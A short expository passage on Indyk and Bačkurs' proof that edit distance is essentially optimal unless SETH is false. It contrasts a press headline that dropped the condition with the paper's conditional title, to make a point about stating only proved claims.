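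Indyk and Artūrs Bačkurs proved that, unless SETH is false, the standard way to measure how much two strings of text differ is essentially the fastest possible. The Boston Globe reported the result in 2015 under a headline about a solution that doesn't exist, and mentioned the condition only at the end of the article. Indyk pointed out that the paper states the condition in its title. Copying the headline into a deductive process would have meant listing an unproved sentence as certain, whereas the conditional statement in the title is still true.
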